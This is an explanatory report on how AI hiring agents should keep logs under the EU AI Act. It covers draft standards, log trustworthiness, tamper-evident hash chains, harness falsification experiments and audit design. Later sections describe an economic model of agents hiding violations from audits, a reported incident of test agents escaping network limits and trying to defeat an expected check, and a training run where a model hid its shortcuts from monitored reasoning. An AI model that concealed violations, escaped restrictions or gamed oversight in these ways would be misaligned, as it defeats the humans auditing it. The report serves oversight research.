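Two draft technical standards give the firm more guidance. The one written for the AI Act is the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. The framework's first part, prEN 18229-1, covers logging. CEN sent this part to its national members for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring agents. Companies that follow it will have a presumption of conformity only if the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal.

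The draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note gives the term a narrower meaning for Article 12. The logs must provide "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for a competent authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

The rejection of applicant 417 could pass both tests. The agent was the version the firm had sold, and the company was using it as intended, to screen job applications. The applicant wants to know whether the score of 41 was fair, but a log could meet this definition without helping anyone find out. The definition also leaves out the deployer, and therefore the recruiter who reviews the log on Friday, although another part of the draft covers monitoring by deployers.

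*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 86 of the Act as entitling people subject to high-risk systems to a meaningful explanation from the deployer. The logistics company can't give rejected applicants that explanation from five lines of tool calls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds a similar bias in existing records of agents that edit code, agents that work in a company's web applications and agents that handle customers' orders and bookings. In all three cases, the records mainly suit developers and evaluators and don't include the means of contesting an action.

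CEN's draft groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12, which are identifying risks and substantial modifications, and supporting monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It has a separate list for remote biometric identification.

Two of the draft's definitions make these classes broader than they look. An "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, so a recruiter's failure to answer a referral could be one. "Harm" includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person affected is unaware of it, so it covers discrimination that an applicant never suspects.

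The draft also ties how long logs are kept to the kind of harm. The provider must check whether the harm from any hazardous situation it has identified is irreversible. If so, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant whose CV went to a stranger might learn of it only a year later, when somebody misuses their address. Under this rule, the Act's six-month minimum would be too short for the log of that email.

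### The international draft standard

CEN's draft relies on *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, for technical detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that this division is deliberate. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one supplies the link to the AI Act that creates the presumption of conformity.

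Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the standard does not appear to have been published as of early December. The details below come from the November 2025 draft, so the final text may differ.

The draft has three groups of triggers, meaning occurrences that cause the system to write a log entry:

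- Operation: software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring: signs of unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, and drift in the model.
- Human oversight: interventions by users or operators.

The third group would help an employer who relies on after-the-fact review, because the log would record a recruiter's correction of a score as a separate entry.

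A log entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises the mandatory contents, which mostly concern errors. They include error codes, retries, fallbacks and escalation, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These help an engineer find a fault. But every call in the rejection of applicant 417 succeeded, so a log with only the mandatory contents might cover a wrong rejection in one line, even if it described a failed email in detail.

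Timestamps should follow the ISO 8601 format, which runs from the year down to the second, and should be as precise as the type of event requires. Whole seconds are too coarse for an agent that makes three tool calls a second. Where feasible, entries should also appear in the order the events happened. If a recruiter pressed the stop button at about the moment the agent sent an email, a court would need timestamps with fractions of a second, or numbered entries, to establish which came first.

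The documentation duties may be the most useful part of the draft. As applicable, the technical documentation must:

- explain and justify how the provider decided which events were relevant and which to log;
- specify how people who control the system interact with it;
- recommend how often to monitor relevant events, and how widely;
- justify the accuracy of the timestamps;
- specify the structure of the log data, and what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

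A regulator could then question which events the firm chose to log, as well as the entries themselves. The firm will probably have to revise that choice because, according to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The draft also lists "user redress" as one possible objective of logging, but the hiring agent's user is the logistics company, and it is not clear that a rejected applicant counts as a user.

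### What ordinary logs leave out

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that when people and AI systems share work, Article 12 requires logging more than inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between the person and the system, such as confusion over who had which role or whether anyone exercised oversight. It therefore proposes also logging changes in who holds authority, the points at which someone was meant to check the system, how misunderstandings were repaired, signs of whether the person and the system understood each other, and who owned the final decision.

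Its schema also compares the system's declared role with the role it plays in practice. The software firm might describe its agent as a tool that assists recruiters. But if the log shows that recruiters changed none of the agent's 1,800 rejections, the agent was in effect making the decisions.

The paper tests its schema on an invented hiring process and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The company's log matters more in the hiring example, because the rejected applicant has only the rejection email, while the airline's customer had a screenshot of the advice.

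A court might not accept this reading of Article 12, which expressly requires a record of the people involved only for remote biometric identification. But the reading is sound advice for an employer who wants to rely on later review.

Even a complete transcript may not show who authorised what. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which proposes a method for labelling the steps in agents' records, notes that when a customer replies to an agent, the record often can't show whether the reply supplied a value, made a choice or authorised a change. The method gives all these replies the same label, and the paper warns that the label does not prove authorisation. If the hiring agent asks "Use 60 as the threshold?" and the recruiter types "yes", the recruiter has confirmed a number but has not given permission to send 1,800 emails. The software should ask for that permission separately and log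 the answer.

A log can also fail to identify the person who used the agent. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, partly to comply with Article 12. The company could then trace calls to the language model, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual user. Identifying users would have required changing how they log in, which could have created privacy problems. A log like that would show that the logistics company had used the agent, but not which recruiter had.

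### When a record can settle a fact

Under the test in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure reliably gets the right answer from the record's contents. If two different situations would leave identical logs, nobody can tell from the log which one occurred. Suppose that at one company a recruiter could have stopped a rejection email, and at another the recruiter's account had lost that permission. If both logs contain only "email sent, 09:14:07", neither shows whether a person could have intervened.

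The paper concludes that a record needs two things, which it calls typing and relation. Typing assigns an event to a legal category, for example by marking an attachment as personal data and its recipient as someone outside the company. A relation connects events, for example by showing that the attachment came from applicant 902's file. The paper applies the test to four questions, which have close equivalents in the hiring case:

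| Question | Example in hiring | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company? | Applicant 902's CV went to applicant 903 | Labels for the file and the recipient |
| Could a person have intervened? | A recruiter wanted to hold an email | Who had the authority, and for how long they could use it |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Answers on a confidential disability form may have affected scores | A link from the form to the score, if there was one, and labels for both |
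| Was the authority valid at the time? | The company withdrew a recruiter's permission on Monday and the agent acted on Tuesday | When the permission began and ended, and what it covered |

The third question is the hardest to answer. One agent may have permission to read the disability forms to compile statistics, while another has permission to score applications. A list of their actions would look harmless even if the first agent had passed what it read to the second.

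The paper claims that a record without typing and relation can raise a suspicion but can't establish the fact. Adding them lets the record serve as evidence, although it may still be false or incomplete, and the people reading it may be incompetent or act too late.

The claim that both elements are necessary is close to true by definition, because nobody can read a fact from a log that doesn't contain it, but it is still a useful check for a company to make before it builds a log. The paper concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records in use already contain both elements. It proposes an experiment in which three panels of practitioners answer the four questions. The first panel would see only the list of actions, the second would also see the links between events, and the third would have the links and the legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions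 that depend on relations, the criterion would fail. The July 2026 version reports no results.

The test excludes fairness and discrimination, which depend on patterns across many decisions. An applicant who alleges age discrimination needs log entries that record the same fields for all 2,400 applicants, including those the agent did not reject.

### Decisions split between several agents

The software firm could divide the work between several agents, with one reading CVs, another scoring them, a third writing to applicants and a fourth assigning the tasks. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, identifies three obstacles to reconstructing a decision made this way:

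- Decision diffusion: the rejection results from a chain of smaller decisions, so there is no single point at which to record it.
- Evidence fragmentation: each agent keeps its own records in its own format, often without a shared case number.
- Responsibility ambiguity: the agent that assigns the work has little view of how the others do it, and they lack the wider context.

Solozobov rates four kinds of system on whether they produce six types of evidence without extra equipment. Systems that follow fixed rules produce five of the six, and systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three. A machine-learning model with a human reviewer produces one, and a group of agents produces none. These ratings are one author's judgements about designs, not measurements, and they exclude simple agents with a fixed routine, so the zero probably doesn't apply to the hiring agent in its original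 form. But they do suggest an easy improvement. If ordinary software, rather than the language model, compares each score with the threshold of 60, the comparison will leave an exact record.

To reconnect the evidence, Solozobov proposes that each agent log the task it received, the limits on it, the rules it consulted, what it delegated and what it returned, with identifiers that link the entries. The agents would not have to disclose their models' private reasoning. If an agent gives reasons for its choices, Solozobov wants independent evidence for them, such as the result of a software check. Even then, the logs would not reveal the language models' own logic.

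The connections between agents need separate log entries. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), which sets out the same types of evidence, found no source in its review that independently proposed recording these connections. For example, an agent that reads CVs might return "0" when it can't find any management experience, and the scoring agent might treat this as meaning that the applicant has none. Each agent's log would look correct, and the mistake would show up only in a record of what the first agent's "0" meant and how the second agent used it.

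Some of this evidence may belong to another company. A supplier of a commercial language model can refuse to disclose how the model works, and Solozobov's scheme can't force it to. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describe how this affects recruitment. A firm that builds a hiring system on someone else's model may lack the information it needs to prove compliance. Its customer then struggles to oversee the system, and applicants bear the effects.

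### What American lenders have to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders using AI could pick reasons from a sample form only if those were the real reasons. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains because it is in Regulation B itself, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

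*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer credit product whose agents checked applicants' identities. One agent retrieved documents, another drew conclusions from them and a third combined the results. To explain an outcome, the lender had to know which document had contributed which factor. The team found that it had to treat messages between agents, rather than model calls, as the main unit of evidence.

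The system had logged the tool calls, but auditors who started from an applicant's case could not reliably find the calls that belonged to it. The team added the case number to every tool call, and internal auditors could then use that number to reconstruct the whole chain. Searching by case number is also quick, because the work depends on the number of events in the case rather than the size of the log.

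The log also needed to record which version of the policy the agents used for each decision. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for some customers, but the agents kept applying it because nobody had yet approved the new version for their use. The system's monitoring missed this, and internal auditors found it. If every case record includes the policy version, a lender can find the affected customers.

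Guda and colleagues also propose that software check the record before a decision becomes final, and send the case to a person if anything is missing. The software firm could do this by holding any rejection email whose entry lacks, say, the model version. The check shows only that someone could reconstruct the decision, not that it was right, and it fails if an agent can bypass the recording software when it uses a tool.

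Outsiders can't verify the team's own account because the lender's records are confidential. The American duty applies to credit, not jobs, but an employer who has to explain a rejection under Article 86 will face much the same difficulty in connecting an outcome with its causes.

### A full entry for applicant 417

The following entry is invented. It covers all five tool calls in one rejection.

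| Field | Recorded value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Applicant 417, batch 12, calls 1 to 5 | What happened |
| Time of email | 2028-01-11T09:14:07.320+01:00 | When it happened |
| Action and result | Standard rejection to the address on the application, no attachment, accepted by the mail server | What happened |
| Instruction | Recruiter R7, 09:03: score the new applications and email a rejection to everyone below 60 | On whose authority |
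| Permission | R7 may reject applicants for supervisor posts; valid at 09:14 | On whose authority |
| Application | File version 1; extracted text includes "site lead, 2019–2024" | On what information |
| Job description | Supervisor, version 3 | On what information |
| Versions | Agent 2.3; model requested; model that answered; scoring instructions 8 | Under which version |
| Rule check | Email rules, version 5: allowed | Under which rules |
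| Score | Team management 5/40, warehouse work 22/35, qualifications 14/25; total 41, threshold 60 | Why |
| Power to intervene | R7 could stop the batch; no hold on emails; 1.5 seconds per applicant | Who could have stopped it |
| Review before sending | None | Who could have stopped it |

The entry includes the text extracted from the CV because the agent scores that text, which may differ from the CV itself. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting information from CVs is still difficult because CVs vary so much in layout and wording.

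The record names two models because the model that answers may not be the one the software requested. *Agentic process evidence* proposes a log with a separate field for each. It requires every process record to name an accountable owner but makes the list of human reviewers optional. For hiring, the review field should be mandatory and contain "none" when there was no review. If it were blank, nobody could tell whether no review took place or the review wasn't recorded.

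The score field shows part of the reason for the decision. On Friday a recruiter can see that applicant 417 lost most of the points on team management. If the recruiter learns that "site lead" meant running a warehouse with 30 staff and raises that rating from 5 to 30, the total becomes 66 and the applicant passes. The software should log the correction as a new entry, with the recruiter's name and both scores, and leave the original unchanged.

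This works only if the model rates each criterion separately and ordinary software adds up the ratings. If the model generates the total of 41 first and the breakdown afterwards, the breakdown is only the agent's explanation of the score. Some screening systems instead turn the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are, so there are no criteria to record. Even in the best design, the log entry doesn't show why the model gave 5 for team management.

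No log entry can show whether applicant 417 would have been a good supervisor. Solozobov gives hiring as an example of a decision whose alternative outcome nobody can observe, because the company never sees how the people it rejects would have done the job.

### What it costs to record more

Storage is the smallest burden of logging. If each entry took up 20 kilobytes, including the extracted text, all 2,400 would need 48 megabytes. ISO/IEC warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, but this matters less for a hiring agent than for a system that steers a vehicle.

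Changing what a tool records takes more work once the tool is built. Guda and colleagues had to alter every tool to accept the case number, then test and validate each one again. They conclude developers should decide what a tool must record before they build it. A company that buys a finished agent will probably have to accept the log as it is or pay for changes, so it should ask to see a sample entry before it signs the contract.

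Recording only some decisions in full would reduce the cost of logging. Solozobov's scheme allows three levels of detail, from a few required fields to a complete record. Lighter records may be enough for tracking overall performance, but they are a poor choice for rejections, because an applicant who complains may be one whose record lacks the details needed to review the decision.

Fuller entries also take time to read. At 30 seconds each, the 1,800 rejections would take 15 hours. Each entry also contains more personal data for the company to protect.

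Some companies may also hesitate to keep a full entry because it could be used as evidence against them. The power-to-intervene field, for example, shows that recruiter R7 had a second and a half to stop the email. Leaving the field out would not hide much, since a regulator could work out the same figure from the timestamps.

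## Whether the record can be trusted

The full entry for applicant 417 helps a regulator or a court only if it is true and nothing relevant is missing from the log around it. The software firm designed the log and its program writes the entries, so a reviewer has mostly the firm's word for both. A log can mislead in four ways:

- An event is missing. The agent sent 1,801 emails and the log lists 1,800.
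- An entry was false from the start. The log lists an email as delivered, but the mail server refused it.
- Someone changed an entry later. The agent rejected applicant 530 by mistake, despite a score of 61, and after a complaint the log gives the score as 41.
- The stated reason is not the real one. The log mentions too little management experience, but the agent marked the applicant down for age.

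A tamper-evident log deals only with changes made later.

### Changes made later

Tamper-evident logs usually use hash chaining. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from both the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

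Here are three entries for applicant 530, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant 530, score 61 | 0000 | 7c2e |
| 2 | Applicant 530, status "rejected" | 7c2e | b91d |
| 3 | Applicant 530, rejection email sent | b91d | 40fa |

Suppose an employee of the software firm wants the score to be 41.

1. The employee changes 61 to 41 in entry 1. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash now gets e508, but the log still has 7c2e, so the change is obvious.
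2. The employee replaces 7c2e with e508 in entry 1. Entry 2 still gives 7c2e as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer fit together.
3. The employee puts e508 into entry 2 and recomputes its hash, which becomes 19d3. Now entry 3 doesn't fit.
4. The employee repairs entry 3 in the same way, and its hash becomes c66a. The whole chain is consistent again, and a checker who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

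After an edit, an ordinary computer could recompute the hashes for all 10,800 entries from the agent's hour of work in well under a second. A hash chain therefore reveals careless edits, but not edits by someone who controls the whole log and knows how the chain works. Digital signatures have the same weakness if that person can also use the signing key.

A firm can make a rewritten chain detectable by giving the latest hash, known as a checkpoint, to someone outside the firm. If a public timestamping service received 40fa at 9:15, a chain that ends in c66a can't be the original. A real hash is often 64 characters long and contains no readable information about applicants, so it is easy to send. Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that without an independent checkpoint, verifying a log cannot rule out a rewritten chain.

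The firm can still rewrite anything it has added since the last checkpoint. The hiring agent finishes its pile in an hour, so a daily checkpoint could leave the whole batch open to changes until the evening, while a checkpoint every minute would leave about 40 decisions open. The logistics company is a poor choice of outsider, because it may be as keen as the software firm to defend a rejection. A checkpoint also shows only that the log has changed, so someone else has to hold a full copy to show what it used to contain.

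A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, even if it is false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay*, a study of the records kept by harnesses. A harness is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

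Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log that the software itself wrote. A model from another vendor also found none, though human annotators did not check this particular result.

### Events that never reached the log

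Logs can lose events without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, Dai and colleagues found 19 records that lacked tool calls the model had made. Across all the harnesses they tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

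The refused calls never took effect, so these records were not wrong about what the agent did, but a reviewer would not learn what it had tried to do. Zhang's PunkGo by default leaves a similar gap when it blocks an action.

A reviewer cannot find an unlogged event by reading the log, however carefully. Finding one requires a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write or change. For the rejection emails, this could be the mail server's delivery log, provided that somebody else runs the server. The reviewer then compares the two logs to find emails that are missing from the agent's log and emails that it lists but that probably never went out. The applicants' copies of the email are a third record, but the company cannot reasonably ask 1,800 people it has just rejected to forward them.

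An email missing from an agent's log does not always prove that the agent did something wrong. In an invented case that Zhao and colleagues work through, a logistics company's agent has a signed and hash-chained log that passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Reviewers cannot tell which of these happened until another record identifies the sender. The company could avoid much of this doubt by giving the agent a mail account that nobody else uses.

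A second record covers only actions that pass through the system that keeps it. The mail server's log will not show that the agent changed a score, so the applicant database needs its own change log that the agent can't edit. If the agent can reach a service that neither system logs, the two logs may agree with each other and still be incomplete.

### Entries that were false from the start

Dai and colleagues tested whether an attentive reviewer would notice a false entry without a second record to compare. They copied 115 records of coding agents at work and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They then asked three language models and 20 people whether anyone had altered the copies, with three people reading each one.

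| Reader | Altered records identified as altered | Unaltered records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues had refined these alterations until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side. Clumsy changes would be easier to spot, but someone with a motive to falsify a log has reason to be careful.

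The readers also did better when they were asked to check the record. When the researchers asked whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records in which the harness had inserted a fabricated sentence. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the fabricated sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. A recruiter who reads the log on Friday to see how the week went is in much the same position as the model in the second case. Missing replies were even harder to detect, and neither of the two models tested could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones.

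Dai and colleagues' remedy was to keep a separate log, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Ordinary software then compared this log with the harness's own record. In one test, the team fixed the comparison rules before collecting any records, and the software caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the team added more exceptions to its rules.

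A falsehood can enter both logs if the harness also gives it to the model. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness change the result of any failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of messages then contained the false result as well. In all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, only the separate record of how the test program had ended showed the failure. Similarly, the hiring agent's harness could report a refused email as delivered. The log of the model's messages would then contain the false report, but the mail server's log would show that the email was refused.

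Whoever runs the separate log could rewrite it too, but the company that supplies the language model may keep its own copy of every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved one supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the separate log exactly. In the hiring case, the model supplier could therefore provide evidence against the software firm, if it keeps the calls long enough and is willing to release them.

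All of these were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The comparison should be easier for a hiring agent that repeats the same five calls, but nobody in this study tested this.

### Claims that records can settle

The second record a company needs depends on what it wants to prove. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks what must be true of an agent before an audit can reach a defensible verdict on a single action. The auditor must be able to recover the action, reconstruct its circumstances, check it against a stated policy and attribute it to whoever or whatever was responsible. The record must also be protected. If a required field is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", however complete the rest of the log is.

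*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a sequel from October 2026 with some of the same authors, extends this to claims about many actions at once. Suppose the logistics company says that "a recruiter approves every attachment". Nobody can check that as it stands. Under the definition that Zhao and colleagues propose, the company would have to specify four things before anyone looks at the records:

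- Policy and version: under version 5 of the email rules, a signed-in recruiter must approve the recipient and the file before the email goes out.
- Actions and period: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in January 2028.
- Records and their writers: the agent's log from the software firm's program, the approval log from the company's login system, and the delivery log from the mail server. The auditor must be able to obtain all three.
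- Decision rule: which findings would support the claim and which would contradict it.

A single email without an approval contradicts the claim, as long as the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the delivery log must cover every email and each email must match an approval. If the records neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it. For example, if the company lost an hour of the approval log when it moved servers, an email from that hour with no surviving approval would be undecidable, because the recruiter may well have approved it. Losing the log is itself a failure, but it does not prove a breach of the email rules.

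Zhao and colleagues set three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. The first is coverage, which requires that any action that broke the policy can be detected from a record that neither the agent nor its operators write. Second, if the policy requires authorisation for the particular recipient and file, there must be evidence of it. A click in the agent's own window is weak evidence because the agent's side recorded it. Third, auditors must assess completeness separately from integrity, since a log can pass every check for tampering and still lack an entry.

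The proof that coverage is necessary compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so it can't show whether every email was approved. Signatures and hash chains verify equally well in either case, and a checkpoint confirms only that nobody has changed the entries since it was made, so none of these would reveal the missing email.

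The proof assumes, for simplicity, that the agent and its operators may leave actions out but never invent any, and that the independent record is accurate. Dai and colleagues' experiments show that software can invent entries as well, so a real auditor's task is harder than the one in the proof. Zhao and colleagues say they have not tested their method, and their worked case uses made-up records.

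Their result still limits what the Friday review can establish. A recruiter who reads only the agent's log may find many mistakes to correct, but cannot confirm from it alone that the agent did nothing else. A company that wants to tell a regulator that the agent did nothing else will also need the mail server's log.

### Why more auditing can leave violations better hidden

An agent that can influence the record might conceal its own actions, just as the person or program running it might. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) model this possibility in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and how much to conceal the unauthorised one. The developer audits at random and penalises the violations it finds. The penalty is part of the agent's training objective, so the developer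 sets its size.

In an example with invented numbers, the penalty is 100 points, and an audit has a 90% chance of finding a violation that the agent doesn't try to hide. If the agent hides the violation, it loses 2 points, but the chance that the audit finds it falls to 10%.

| Gain from the violation | If the developer audits 1% of actions | If the developer audits 5% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Violates openly | Complies |
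| 10 points | Violates openly, 0.9% chance of detection | Violates and hides it, 0.5% chance of detection |

At an audit rate of 1%, an agent that commits a violation openly loses an average of 0.9 points in penalties (1% × 90% × 100). It would lose 2.1 points by hiding the violation, including the effort, so it does better by acting openly. At 5%, it would lose 4.5 points by acting openly and 2.5 by hiding. An agent that would gain only 2 points from the violation now does better by complying. An agent that would gain 10 points still commits the violation but hides it, so the developer is less likely to catch it than before, despite auditing five times as often.

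The paper's main warning for anyone who reviews logs is that if a company audits more and finds fewer violations, the log alone may not show whether the agent is behaving better or the remaining violations are better hidden.

To deter every violation, the developer has to audit at least (g − k) ÷ (d × S) of all actions, where g is the agent's gain, k is what it gives up to hide the evidence, d is the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and S is the penalty. The developer has to use the degree of concealment that gives the highest audit rate. In the example, a gain of 10 points requires a rate of 8 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 80%. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the rate falls to 8%. But if the agent can destroy all the evidence by giving up less than it gains, d is zero and no penalty or audit rate is high enough.

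Records that the agent cannot alter therefore help the auditor afterwards and can also lower the required audit rate. In the example, if an outside record increased the chance of finding a hidden violation from 10% to 50%, the required audit rate would fall from 80% to 16% with the same penalty.

Rare audits with heavy penalties work only if the agent can't find out in advance which actions the developer will audit. At the logistics company, the recruiter should therefore draw the Friday sample at random after the agent has finished, and keep the list where the agent can't read it. Gans and Holden also recommend reducing what an agent gains from a violation, for example by giving it credit for stopping. If the hiring agent can't open a CV, it should be able to pass the application to a recruiter without losing credit for an unfinished task.

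As Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, the result is a prediction from a particular model of incentives, not a measured failure rate. Real agents may not weigh gains and penalties as neatly as the model assumes, and Gans and Holden accept that a nominal penalty need not change an agent's choices. They also apply the model to a real incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a check on their methods and tried to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. The evidence of the main violation survived. The attempts fit the idea that the prospect of an audit can encourage concealment, but we can learn little from one incident about how often it does.

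The hiring agent has few opportunities of this kind if its only tools are the five it needs for a rejection, but an agent with general access to a company's computers, including the ones that store the logs, has many more.

### The agent's written reasoning

A log can be complete and unaltered and still contain a reason that had little to do with the decision. Many agents generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a company can log it. This should be better evidence than an explanation the agent generates days later, because the model may have relied on the reasoning when it acted. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, agents can solve some tasks only if certain content appears in their reasoning. Scoring a CV is probably not one of those tasks, since a model can produce a number without writing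 anything first. According to the report, it is also well established that a model's reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on.

Training can make the mismatch worse. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning credit without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, including a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

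During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

We can't tell from one small run how large this effect would be elsewhere, but it should worry a firm that wants its logs to look respectable. If the software firm finds the words "probably too old for this" in its agent's reasoning and trains the agent not to write such things, the agent may stop writing them but still mark older applicants down. A recruiter reading the log would then no longer see the evidence of discrimination.

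Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some design changes increased models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that some kinds of further training increased their ability to control what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view on 2 December from its own tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening.

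The best check on a stated reason is to compare it with what the agent does, because behaviour is harder to make look acceptable than written reasoning. The software firm could take applicant 417's CV, change only the dates that reveal age, and have the same version of the agent score both copies many times. If the scores for the two copies differ consistently, age affects them, whatever reasons the agent gave. This doesn't prove that age decided the original score of 41, because a model's output varies from run to run. The check also works only for factors that someone thinks to test.

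### A developer's account of its own risks

The same problem arises when an AI developer reports on the risks of its own models. The developer decides what to investigate and what to include, so a report can be accurate in every sentence and still understate the risk. Outsiders can check for this only if they can see material the developer did not choose for the report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that illustrate the difference. For one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who works only from the report can find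 a weak argument in it but has little chance of finding an incident it leaves out.

METR had much better access for its next review, in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed, under an approach to transparency that METR had published in October. Readers would then at least know that something important was missing, which they can't learn from most logs.

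*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of auditing, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The logistics company will never get that sort of access to the software firm. It could still ask for a contract that lets an outside auditor choose which records to inspect and requires the firm to say when it has withheld any.

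## Whether review comes soon enough to prevent harm

Even a complete and accurate log can't prevent harm until someone reads it, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. The number of decisions exposed to an unnoticed fault is the number the agent makes per hour multiplied by the hours before someone reviews the log.

The hiring agent processed the logistics company's 2,400 applications in an hour. Suppose the company's parent group now runs the same agent all day, at 40 decisions a minute, on applications to all its businesses.

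| Time until someone looks | Decisions already made | Faulty decisions, if one in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3 | Almost certainly none |
| 1 minute | 40 | Probably none |
| 1 hour | 2,400 | 2 or 3 |
| An eight-hour day | 19,200 | About 19 |
| Five such days | 96,000 | About 96 |

If a fault affects every application, the middle column is also the number of people it harms.

### What one reviewer can find in a day

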